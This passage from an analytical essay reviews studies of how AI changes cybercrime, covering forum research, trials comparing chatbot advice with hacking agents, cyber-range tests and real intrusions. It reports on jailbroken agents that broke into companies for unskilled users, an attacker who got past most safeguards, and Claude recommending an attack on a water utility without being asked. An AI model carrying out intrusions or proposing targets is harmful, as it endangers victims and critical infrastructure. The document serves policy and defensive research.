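*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this came about. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small numbers of fairly skilled enthusiasts met on electronic bulletin boards, wrote their own tools and tried to break into company and government networks, often with surprising success. The web brought in many more people during the 1990s. Beginners, whom experienced hackers called "script kiddies" or "skids", ran other people's tools without really understanding them, and some picked up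 skills along the way.

The tools were still awkward to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Sellers then found they could make more money by running the tools themselves and charging for access. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, the trade in ready-made tools, access and labour that lets buyers commit cybercrime without having the skills themselves.

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how this change happened with Zeus, a program that appeared in 2007 and stole banking details. Early customers paid several thousand dollars for a copy, then had to tailor it to particular banks and get it onto victims' computers. After someone leaked the program's source code, hardly anyone had a reason to buy it, so sellers instead began charging customers a monthly fee to configure and maintain it.

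Denial-of-service attacks, which send a website or an internet connection so much traffic that it stops working, became even easier to buy. Attackers once needed a crowd of volunteers or their own network of hijacked computers, but now they can pay a "booter" service through a website. Many customers just want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and they need no technical skill.

A booter's customers pay someone else to carry out the crime, and an AI agent now offers the same kind of help. For these crimes, an agent therefore gives criminals extra help only if it is cheaper, better or easier to find than a service already on sale. It might well be easier to find, since buyers of these services have to pick out honest sellers in communities full of scammers, as Collier and colleagues point out. Criminals who used an agent to steal would still have to turn what they stole into money.

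### Boredom and ice-cream stalls

Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who helped run booters, and studied posts on cybercrime forums. Their interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance, such as renting and configuring servers, moving everything when a hosting company threw the service out, and answering customers who couldn't work out how to use it. Few competent people were willing to manage the servers, and when one of them quit, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Forum moderators often worked for nothing or for about $20 a month. Hackers had little respect for this work, and some of the people doing it burned out and shut their services down.

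Outsiders tend to think cybercrime is more sophisticated than it is. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that organisations report almost every cybercrime as a "sophisticated attack", although most are run-of-the-mill. They blame incentives. An obvious one is that a company looks less careless if its attacker was highly skilled.

If a lack of skill doesn't usually stop a cybercrime from spreading, something else must. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a criminal technique into six parts. The table applies these to booters, with details from Collier and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues.

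| Stage | What it means for booters |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Badly configured machines are online, and gamers want to disrupt their opponents |
| Barriers to entry | Running a network of hijacked computers takes skill |
| Ways to grow | Operators sell attacks through a website to customers without skills |
| Bottlenecks | Few people will do the server work |
| Weak defences | Operators can move to a new hosting company after a shutdown |
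| Saturation | Rival operators compete for the same machines and customers |

A technique can stall at any of these stages. Cybercriminals also have trouble paying for growth because they can't borrow from a bank or sell shares. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare them to people running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

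Lack of skill is a barrier at the second stage, entry. An AI that taught beginners to program would help them past it, but if customers were already scarce, the newcomers would mostly take business from one another. An AI that took over the tedious work of maintaining servers would remove the bottleneck, and could help a booter more than teaching would. Tedious administration is therefore a plausible limiting step for many criminal services, and execution uplift there could be large even if the AI never did anything that looked like hacking.

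### What forum users did with AI

To find out whether AI was having effects like these, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words connected with AI. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between the start of November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. This number is a large overestimate of how much criminals were discussing AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single matching post brought in a whole thread.

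Two researchers read about 3,200 of the threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. Of those 3,200, they picked 600 at random, half of them spread across topics. A small AI model selected the rest as likely to be about coding or hacking with AI. The threads it selected were longer and more detailed, but alone they would have made coding look far more important than it was. Other uses of AI were much more common in the random samples.

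Beginners got little from AI. Many tried "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting the AI write it. When the program failed, people who couldn't code didn't know what had broken or what to ask for next. It was also easier to use the working scripts already circulating on the same forums, which sellers gave away once they had become less effective. When one user posted a tutorial on disguising malware with AI, another replied that a security analyst up against such methods could finish a day's work in an hour.

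Beginners showed great interest in "dark AI", chatbots sold as built for crime, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used these chatbots to learn a skill or build a working tool. People who said they had developed one much-publicised product admitted it was just an ordinary chatbot without restrictions.

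People who could already program did save time by using AI instead of searching for error messages or copying examples, though checking the results used up some of the time saved. One had tried ten email-sorting scripts that didn't do what he wanted before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the successes, including this one, came from legitimate jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better.

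Experienced people gained most, as in the Florida custody study, though here the AI carried out a step as well as teaching. They benefited because they could do the other steps themselves.

AI made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated. Some forum users fill websites with cheap text, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. Each page earns little, so they need thousands, and AI can write them. Others used AI to make social media bots seem more human, or to write messages for romance fraud. This is what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift.

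Even here, people had to do a lot of the work. They edited the text, managed the accounts and released material slowly so that the platforms would not ban them. A typical scheme for selling AI-written e-books involved hours of copying and pasting, and such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI helped these users produce more pages, but each page was worth less because fewer people visited the websites once Google started answering searches with its own AI summaries.

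Safeguards also seem to have held some people back. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that ways around the restrictions on mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, were surprised to find themselves defending its safeguards. They conclude that even imperfect restrictions add enough trouble and expense to discourage large-scale use.

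### More programs, no more money

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The main change was that coding with AI became normal on the forums from January, at about the same time as in the legitimate software industry. People mostly used it for the ordinary programming any online business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many users now had programs they didn't understand and couldn't maintain.

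The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The researchers read only 575 threads, and the AI model had picked all but 27 of them. They say that threads chosen this way exaggerate how much people code with AI. In a separate keyword count, mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, so the trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The finding about beginners is a little more secure, because expertise still mattered even in threads selected for showing interest in AI coding. But that finding may also be biased, because people who are stuck are more likely to post than people who aren't.

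People who finished a program could still struggle to make money from it. Since January, forum users have regularly announced AI-assisted projects, then complained that nobody will pay for them. Users also reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. In one typical thread about money, people said they supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

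These complaints suggest that AI lowered the skill barrier, at least for routine programming. If a customer can get a simple program from a chatbot, he won't pay a forum member much to write it. But when everyone can produce more software, no one gains an advantage, and buyers are no easier to find. In Anderson and colleagues' scheme, the market has become saturated. Prices may also have fallen because programmers who lost legitimate work started competing for criminal work.

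Many forum users have day jobs in IT, and according to the University of Strathclyde, where Thomas works, they are panicking about losing those jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could affect cybercrime more than AI tools do, by pushing skilled developers into it. That would increase the number of capable offenders without AI making anyone more capable. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos also found hackers afraid that AI would take work away from them.

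### Why newcomers still wanted people

Beginners could have left the forums and asked a chatbot for instructions, but many stayed because they wanted company. Some long threads about dark AI contained nothing practical. Hughes and colleagues interpret these threads as a shared pastime in which people enjoyed imagining the future of hacking and behaving like hackers.

Forum users objected strongly to AI on their forums. Some members had begun posting long AI-written explanations to build their reputations, and a few forum owners had added chatbots, hoping to revive interest. One user replied that he came for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere if he wanted one. On programming forums, members looked for signs of AI-written code and treated it as a breach of their values. Others tried to fit AI into the old hierarchy, arguing that only a real hacker could use it well.

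Sutherland would have expected this, because he thought that people learn motives along with techniques. A chatbot can explain a technique, but other hackers wouldn't notice praise from it for a beginner's first success, so it may be poor at drawing people into hacking. This matters less for someone who already has a motive, such as a fraudster in debt, who may have no interest in becoming a hacker.

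### Were the better hackers doing something else?

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so their users may be less skilled than other cybercriminals. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers elite forums, which vet their members or admit them only by invitation. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a security company that monitors both kinds of forum. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept the 163 that were relevant. These contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. About 45% of the conversations came from two of the elite forums.

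The more skilled hackers were also undecided. Dupont and colleagues rated nearly a third of the conversations as technically advanced, yet concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". Users named 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed many of them as scams or repackaged chatbots. Participants had more promising ideas for fraud than for malware, such as rehearsing a deception with a chatbot or giving call-centre staff suggestions during a call.

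Some forum users showed stronger interest in AI. In March 2025 members of one elite forum asked for a section devoted to it, and the administrators created one. One experienced user called AI a huge time saver and worried about what a beginner might do with it. Another insisted that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then wondered whether he was just protecting his job. The same doubt applies to much of the forum evidence, because protecting their jobs gives skilled hackers a reason to say that AI rewards skill, just as it gave weapons designers a reason to say that computers could not replace their judgement.

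The two studies agree about dark AI and malware, and that AI is more promising for fraud. They selected threads differently, which makes it less likely that a faulty search produced the result. But both rely on what offenders choose to write in front of other people, so they could easily miss the same things. Dupont and colleagues also stopped collecting data before AI coding became common on the forums.

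### What the forums can't show

Offenders who have found something profitable have good reasons to keep quiet, because talking attracts competitors and the police. One user in the CrimeBB data remarked that the few people who succeed in making money with AI-generated influencers would never want attention. Some of the people who do talk are undercover analysts, who post regularly to keep their cover.

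Hughes and colleagues reply that useful techniques rarely stay secret for long. In the past, when a tool worked, people on the forums soon sold it, wrote guides to it or offered help with it. Anyone who could show that AI had made them a capable hacker would also have gained status and customers. The researchers did find such discussion where AI was useful, as with automated websites.

This is a good argument against the idea that thousands of forum users were secretly getting rich, but it works less well as a general rule. Discussion of automated articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success because people stop discussing a method once it is routine. A lack of discussion can therefore mean that a technique is either unused or routine. An early peak helps to distinguish the two, but a technique that spread only among people who already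 knew one another might never produce one.

Professional groups might keep a technique to themselves in this way. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercrime as an industry with coders, managers and protectors, in which some groups resemble firms. DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya, were highly organised. A firm with its own programmers has little reason to ask strangers for help, and could test an agent for months without mentioning it on a forum. The elite forums that Dupont and colleagues studied include some of these professionals, but not their private conversations. Hackers working for governments are almost entirely missing from both studies, and some intrusions that AI companies have reported don't fit the forum findings at all.

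The newcomers that AI is most likely to create may also be missing from the forums. Someone who gets an agent to do everything doesn't need to ask for a script, a tutor or an accomplice, so they may never join. Hughes and colleagues accept that the real innovation could be happening among AI enthusiasts elsewhere. Their finding that beginners gained little covers beginners who went to cybercrime forums, who may disproportionately be people who wanted company or couldn't get AI to do what they needed.

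Since July 2026, more signs have appeared of the trade that Hughes and colleagues said they would expect if AI were transforming hacking. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports a subscription service that Sophos found for sale in September. The service sounds much like the dark AI of 2023. In October, *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) described criminals trading prompts, tools and access in order to expand existing kinds of fraud, which fits the forum studies well.

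An autonomous hacking tool would be a bigger change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found one for sale on criminal forums, running on AI models that someone else was paying for. Bitsight also measured a 67% rise in talk about AI agents. But security companies benefit from alarming customers, and Hughes and colleagues found plenty of talk about dark AI but not much use of it. Repeat customers, rival sellers and paid technical support would be better evidence that the tool works, since all of these appeared when earlier criminal tools became popular.

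## What changes when an AI agent does the hacking instead of advising a person?

Forum posts show only what offenders are willing to say about AI, so researchers have to watch beginners use it to find out what it lets them do. RAND has published two studies built on the same hacking challenges. In the first, people did the hacking with advice from AI, and in the second, an AI agent did the hacking. Together, the studies come closest to a direct comparison of information uplift with execution uplift.

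In these capture-the-flag challenges, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, the flag, to prove they got in.

### Eight hours with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the first study to learn how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could consult leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete intrusion, and participants had eight hours.

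Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, and the trial was small for detecting differences of this size. Even if novices had made up half the sample, with about 39 in each group, an 18-point difference would have had a margin of error of around 20 points either way, so AI may have helped novices a lot on the easiest chain or hardly at all.

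Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue, but did not improve their performance on every later question. Stenersen's description of the internet as a pre-school for militants would fit these novices quite well.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The figures may understate the time saved because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, their slow times would have lowered the AI group's average speed. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

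### Under an hour with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the 2026 models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and that the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage fees. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

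Claude Code can write and run the kind of hacking program that script kiddies used to get from other people. Sperisen and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks with such programs. Some people would still find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can talk them through it.

Comparing the two studies suggests that execution was the limiting step, because advice made little difference and the obstacle disappeared once an AI did the work. But RAND also used newer models and replaced novices with researchers who had already run a trial on these challenges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the AI act. In one case, an agent also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made against the target. Real attackers may get the same advantage on a network that its owners have only partly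 repaired, but that agent would have been slower on a fresh target.

The studies tested 2025 models as advisers and 2026 models as agents, so they don't show how the older models would have done as agents or how much people would have achieved with advice from the newer ones. Research on automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, often has the same flaw. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, complain that papers introduce a new agent design and a new underlying model together, so readers can't easily tell which produced the high score.

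Newer models alone should have made some difference. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured in a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 between August 2025, when the models in RAND's trial were current, and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Whether that was enough to turn near-total failure into complete success depends on how far the harder chains had exceeded the earlier models' abilities.

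### The same models as advisers and as agents

A university hacking competition separates the two causes better. Tang, Janis and colleagues set 17 new challenges for a 24-hour contest with 95 players (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). Of these players, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant running on any of three Claude models. The researchers also ran the three models as agents on the same challenges, using four agent programs. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

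| Agent program | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security company's own agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best combination would have come second among the human teams, running for about four hours at a cost of about $95. With Opus 4.1, the same agent would have come fifth. Opus 4.1 was one of the models that advised people in RAND's trial, so a model of that generation could already outperform most human teams when it did the work itself. *AI Agents vs Humans*, a test by the security company Wiz, found something similar for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also in RAND's trial. As agents, they were generally very good at tasks someone had pointed them towards, but the results changed when they had less direction.

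The comparison with human teams is rough. Most of the players in the study were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest. Each agent got up to three attempts at each challenge, and the Claude Code figures come from the best of six versions of its instructions. The agents' scores also don't measure how well these players would have done using an agent.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of agent program. Averaged over the four programs, the success rate was 15% with Haiku 3.5, 35% with Opus 4.1 and 49% with Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the worst program with the best added only two solved challenges with Haiku 3.5, but eight with Opus 4.1 and nine with Sonnet 4.5. A good agent program therefore helps little until the model inside it is good enough, and there may be no fixed answer to how much of RAND's result came from the model and how much from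 letting it act. A trial that varied the two separately would show whether they combine in the same way on RAND's challenges. The best guess is that agents built on 2025 models would have solved some of those challenges, and that the newer models made it quick and cheap to solve them all.

### Why people got less out of the same models

Tang and colleagues also read the players' conversations with the chat assistant. Before the contest, 80% of players said they would work with it by trial and error, but players most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. When the AI suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. In many of these conversations, the AI was already choosing the steps for the person to type in.

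The players struggled to tell the AI what it needed to know, rather than to type in commands. Skilled players passed on error messages, odd details they had noticed and their own theories about the challenge, while beginners gave it little information and then followed it down dead ends. An agent can read the error messages itself. Active Site's laboratory novices had much the same problem, since many never showed the AI a picture of their work. If this explains RAND's results too, the agent helped mainly because nobody had to describe a situation they didn't understand.

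Experience with AI made up for some of the missing knowledge. Among players who knew little about hacking but had often used AI on security problems, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of players with neither kind of experience. These groups were small, and the players rated their own expertise. People new to AI also got nearly all the refusals, sometimes because they worded their requests badly, as when one asked outright for a target's social security number.

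A few beginners did well with advice alone. One player with no experience kept asking questions, used the answers on the next challenge and finished second among the complete beginners. This player said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask, but solved several challenges that they could not have solved without the advice. AI advice can therefore help people hack if they are patient enough to learn, though most of the beginners in this contest lacked that patience.

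### Can a beginner direct an agent?

Novices could probably direct an agent, because the instructions in RAND's second study were so simple, but no novice took part in that study. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which novices direct hacking agents. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed only one undergraduate, who had no hacking experience, and found that using an agent made it easier to get started.

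Reports on a much larger contest contradict each other about whether AI helps less skilled teams. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that supervised AI agents with 958 all-human teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the all-human teams, and that AI's advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports big gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones.

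Both reports could be accurate if they use different measures. A team's rank in a contest depends partly on its use of AI, so it doesn't show how skilled the members were beforehand. Teams also chose whether to use agents, and those that did may have been more motivated or better prepared. The contest shows that agents and people can work well together, but not who benefits most.

Expertise can still help an agent that gets stuck. After the university contest, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and occasionally helping. It solved two more, enough to win. In one of them, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to fix a fault in its own working environment. Someone with the right experience told it to approach the problem differently, but a novice might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

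Using an agent may also leave people no more skilled than before. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) draws on six years of data from a training platform and concludes that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. An offender who relies on an agent this way has little criminal capital of his own, so if the AI company bans his account, he loses most of his ability until he finds another agent.

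### From single challenges to whole networks

AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an attacker must move through machine by machine. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges so cheaply, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Success on those challenges therefore did not mean that a model could take over a whole company network.

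That gap soon closed. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and had finished a second range that no model had completed before. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of The Last Ones.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

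The AI acted alone in all these tests, so they show what better models can achieve without any change in who does the work. They also suggest why an AI can contribute less through conversation. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, in a single run on The Last Ones, and the models were still making progress at that limit. Nobody could pass on that much work by copying and pasting. The students' conversations in Tang and colleagues' study averaged about 60 messages per person over the 24-hour contest.

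### Targets that don't fight back

RAND's targets were passive, and so were AISI's earlier ranges, where the attacker also started with access to the network. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. They could therefore retry without consequence, and five independent attempts would raise a 30% chance of success to about 83%. On a network with alert staff, defenders might notice the first clumsy attempt and block the attacker from trying again.

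Zero Energy addresses part of this objection, because the models had to get past better security and find their own way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. But strong security settings cannot fully replace human defenders, who can notice an intruder and remove him. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but acknowledge that these are expensive and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Testing attackers alone also ignores the fact that defenders can use AI. Attacks on real organisations give some idea of how agents cope when somebody may be watching.

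AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so a member of the public using the same models might get much less help. Safeguards are far weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up with it between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that such a large jump might take longer to match.

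GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell from such runs whether a model stalled because a step was too hard for its hacking skills or because it could no longer carry out a long plan.

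## What do real intrusions carried out with AI show?

Unlike someone running a test, a real intruder has to choose a target, avoid anyone watching the network and find a use for what he steals. AI companies can see some attempted intrusions because they keep records of how people use their models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give detailed results from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to see which parts of an attack the user had given to Claude.

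Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to help develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to help disguise files or programs from security software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 0-to-100 risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Several other kinds of work inside a network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample.

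When someone has Claude move through a network, they are delegating work that depends on what Claude finds on each machine, which is hard to do from instructions written in advance. More users seem to be delegating this kind of work. The share of users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

### What goes into the risk score?

The score has three parts. A user can get up to 35 points for intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for the harm done or threatened. The interface points are highest for agentic coding tools and for interfaces that let other programs use the model. Claude grades the user's skill based on what the user typed and which tools were used.

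Some of the results follow from how Anthropic built the score. Guru and colleagues explain that work inside a victim's network carries some of the heaviest weights, which helps explain why the people who do it score as the riskiest. The score also counts how well the model can provide the help requested, so it could have risen during the year because Anthropic released better models, even if users had asked for the same things. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

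The skill grade may also be unreliable. When an agent does most of the work, the record mixes the agent's skill with the user's, and an AI grader may struggle to separate them. Errors in this grade hardly affect the total score, because the ranking of accounts stays almost the same without it (a correlation of 0.96). But Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much AI helps someone, because the skill grade correlates weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). A bad measure of skill would produce a weak correlation even if skill mattered a great deal.

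People who used only the chat interface scored about the same as people who used only agentic tools, which is odd because agentic tools earn extra points. Selection may explain this. Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, and a chat user may have had to do something unusually serious to leave that much evidence. This selection may also have inflated the share of accounts that misused Claude Code, which was 80%.

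The changes in what people asked for are modest, but they are better evidence than the score because they don't depend on Anthropic's weighting. Between the two halves of the year, requests for help developing tools fell by 12%, while searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by about 9%.

Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. Some of the other 93.5% may have moved through networks by hand or with another company's model, and many may never have got into a network. Logs from attackers' own computers can fill some of this gap. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs of this kind that the security group Cisco Talos collected. They cover AI tools from several companies.

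### Who did what in five intrusions

Individual cases show more clearly how people and AI divided the work.

| Case | What the person supplied | What the AI did | What failed or is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Targets, software built around the agent, the final decision to take data | Explored networks, broke in, moved through them, gathered data | Anthropic detected and stopped it |
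| Novice who breached 14 companies, June 2026 | Vague instructions | Found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, checked the results | Concealment; no confirmed profit |
| Intruder into more than 100 companies' websites, October 2026 | Targets and a very short set of instructions | Probed each site for hours and broke in | Concealment; most attempts; profit unknown |
| French-speaking operator, November 2026 | 1,801 short orders | Wrote the tools, broke in, copied data | Concealment; several targets resisted |
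| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | Direction of a wider search for targets | Spotted the utility and proposed attacking it | The attack itself |

The spies were the most capable people in the table. They connected Claude Code to existing security-testing programs so that it could carry out successive stages of an attack, and Claude chose what to investigate next without waiting for them. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in the catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The software that let Claude link those techniques together set the group apart. People who could build such software could probably have hacked some of the same targets themselves, so AI mainly replaced the labour of a larger team.

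That software is now much easier to get. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that anyone can download programs that reproduce much of it. In most of the hacking operations described in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what it had stolen. Anthropic warned that these were its most notable cases, not typical misuse.

The novice is better evidence that an agent can make up for missing skill. He had taken over a server and was using it to attack other companies when its owner noticed, copied his files and passed them to a friend at the security research group OALABS. Claude Code had driven most of his attacks, with some use of OpenAI's Codex, according to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, according to Help Net Security's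 *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). In many of them he typed a vague prompt and Claude worked out the rest. He also got past most of the agents' safeguards easily.

These records are much more informative than the chat logs from Las Vegas and Palm Springs because they contain both the request and the work that followed. They still don't show what he would have managed without AI, using the ready-made tools that unskilled hackers have used for decades.

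ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator so unskilled that he couldn't find the files his agent had produced. The security company SOCRadar calls him BabidiGhost. In nine days the agent targeted more than 50 organisations and sets of data, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. It got in through familiar weaknesses such as a poor password and an outdated program. Software for exploiting that program was already public, so a patient beginner might have stolen the insurer's database without AI.

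Without the agent, the hacker would have had much more trouble attacking 50 targets in nine days. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent also rewrote its tools and changed its approach when blocked, without the hacker telling it to. Ready-made tools can't do that, and a beginner who is stuck often doesn't know what to try next. So the agent probably had a larger advantage over older tools at well-run organisations than at careless ones. Even so, it often failed. Of the 14 targets SOCRadar studied closely, the agent broke fully into two and partly into three. Four resisted, and the agent only gathered information about the other five. One cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of its attack programs.

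The October intruder's case shows that such failures matter little when attempts take little effort. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the case by searching the internet for unprotected control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) identifies more than 20 panels that criminals were probably using. Fourteen belonged to one Chinese-language operation with over 1,100 attack projects, aimed mainly at online shops and payment systems.

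The Reuters story *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes that operation to a single hacker, whose instructions on how to break in took fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, usually after about 23 hours' work. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of AI processing. At roughly $4 per attempt, or $50 per success, the hacker could easily afford to fail eleven times out of twelve.

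If a person had needed as long as the agents did, 100 successes would have taken 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the failures would have taken far longer. No adviser could provide volume uplift on this scale. It is less clear whether the hacker also gained an ability. The hacker fed tasks to agents automatically through 14 control panels, and may have been a competent programmer. The short instructions show only how little the hacker had to do, not how skilled they were. The agents' work was certainly above a beginner's level. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, said of one intrusion that it was "not script kiddie stuff".

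In Monterrey, the idea of attacking a water utility came from AI. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who was using Claude to search more widely for targets. Without being asked, Claude found the utility's control system, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. Letkemann's burglar had likewise switched crimes after hearing other prisoners mention one he had never considered. The attack on the utility failed, but an AI that looks for targets can apparently lead someone towards a far more dangerous crime than the one he had in mind.

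### Hiding and getting paid

The agents did much better at breaking in than their users did at staying hidden. BabidiGhost left his working folder, including every order he had typed, open to the internet. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the novice's logs revealed his identity and location. The October intruder didn't put a password on the control panels. An agent could have warned all three, but only if they had thought to ask or had used an agent that gave such warnings unprompted.

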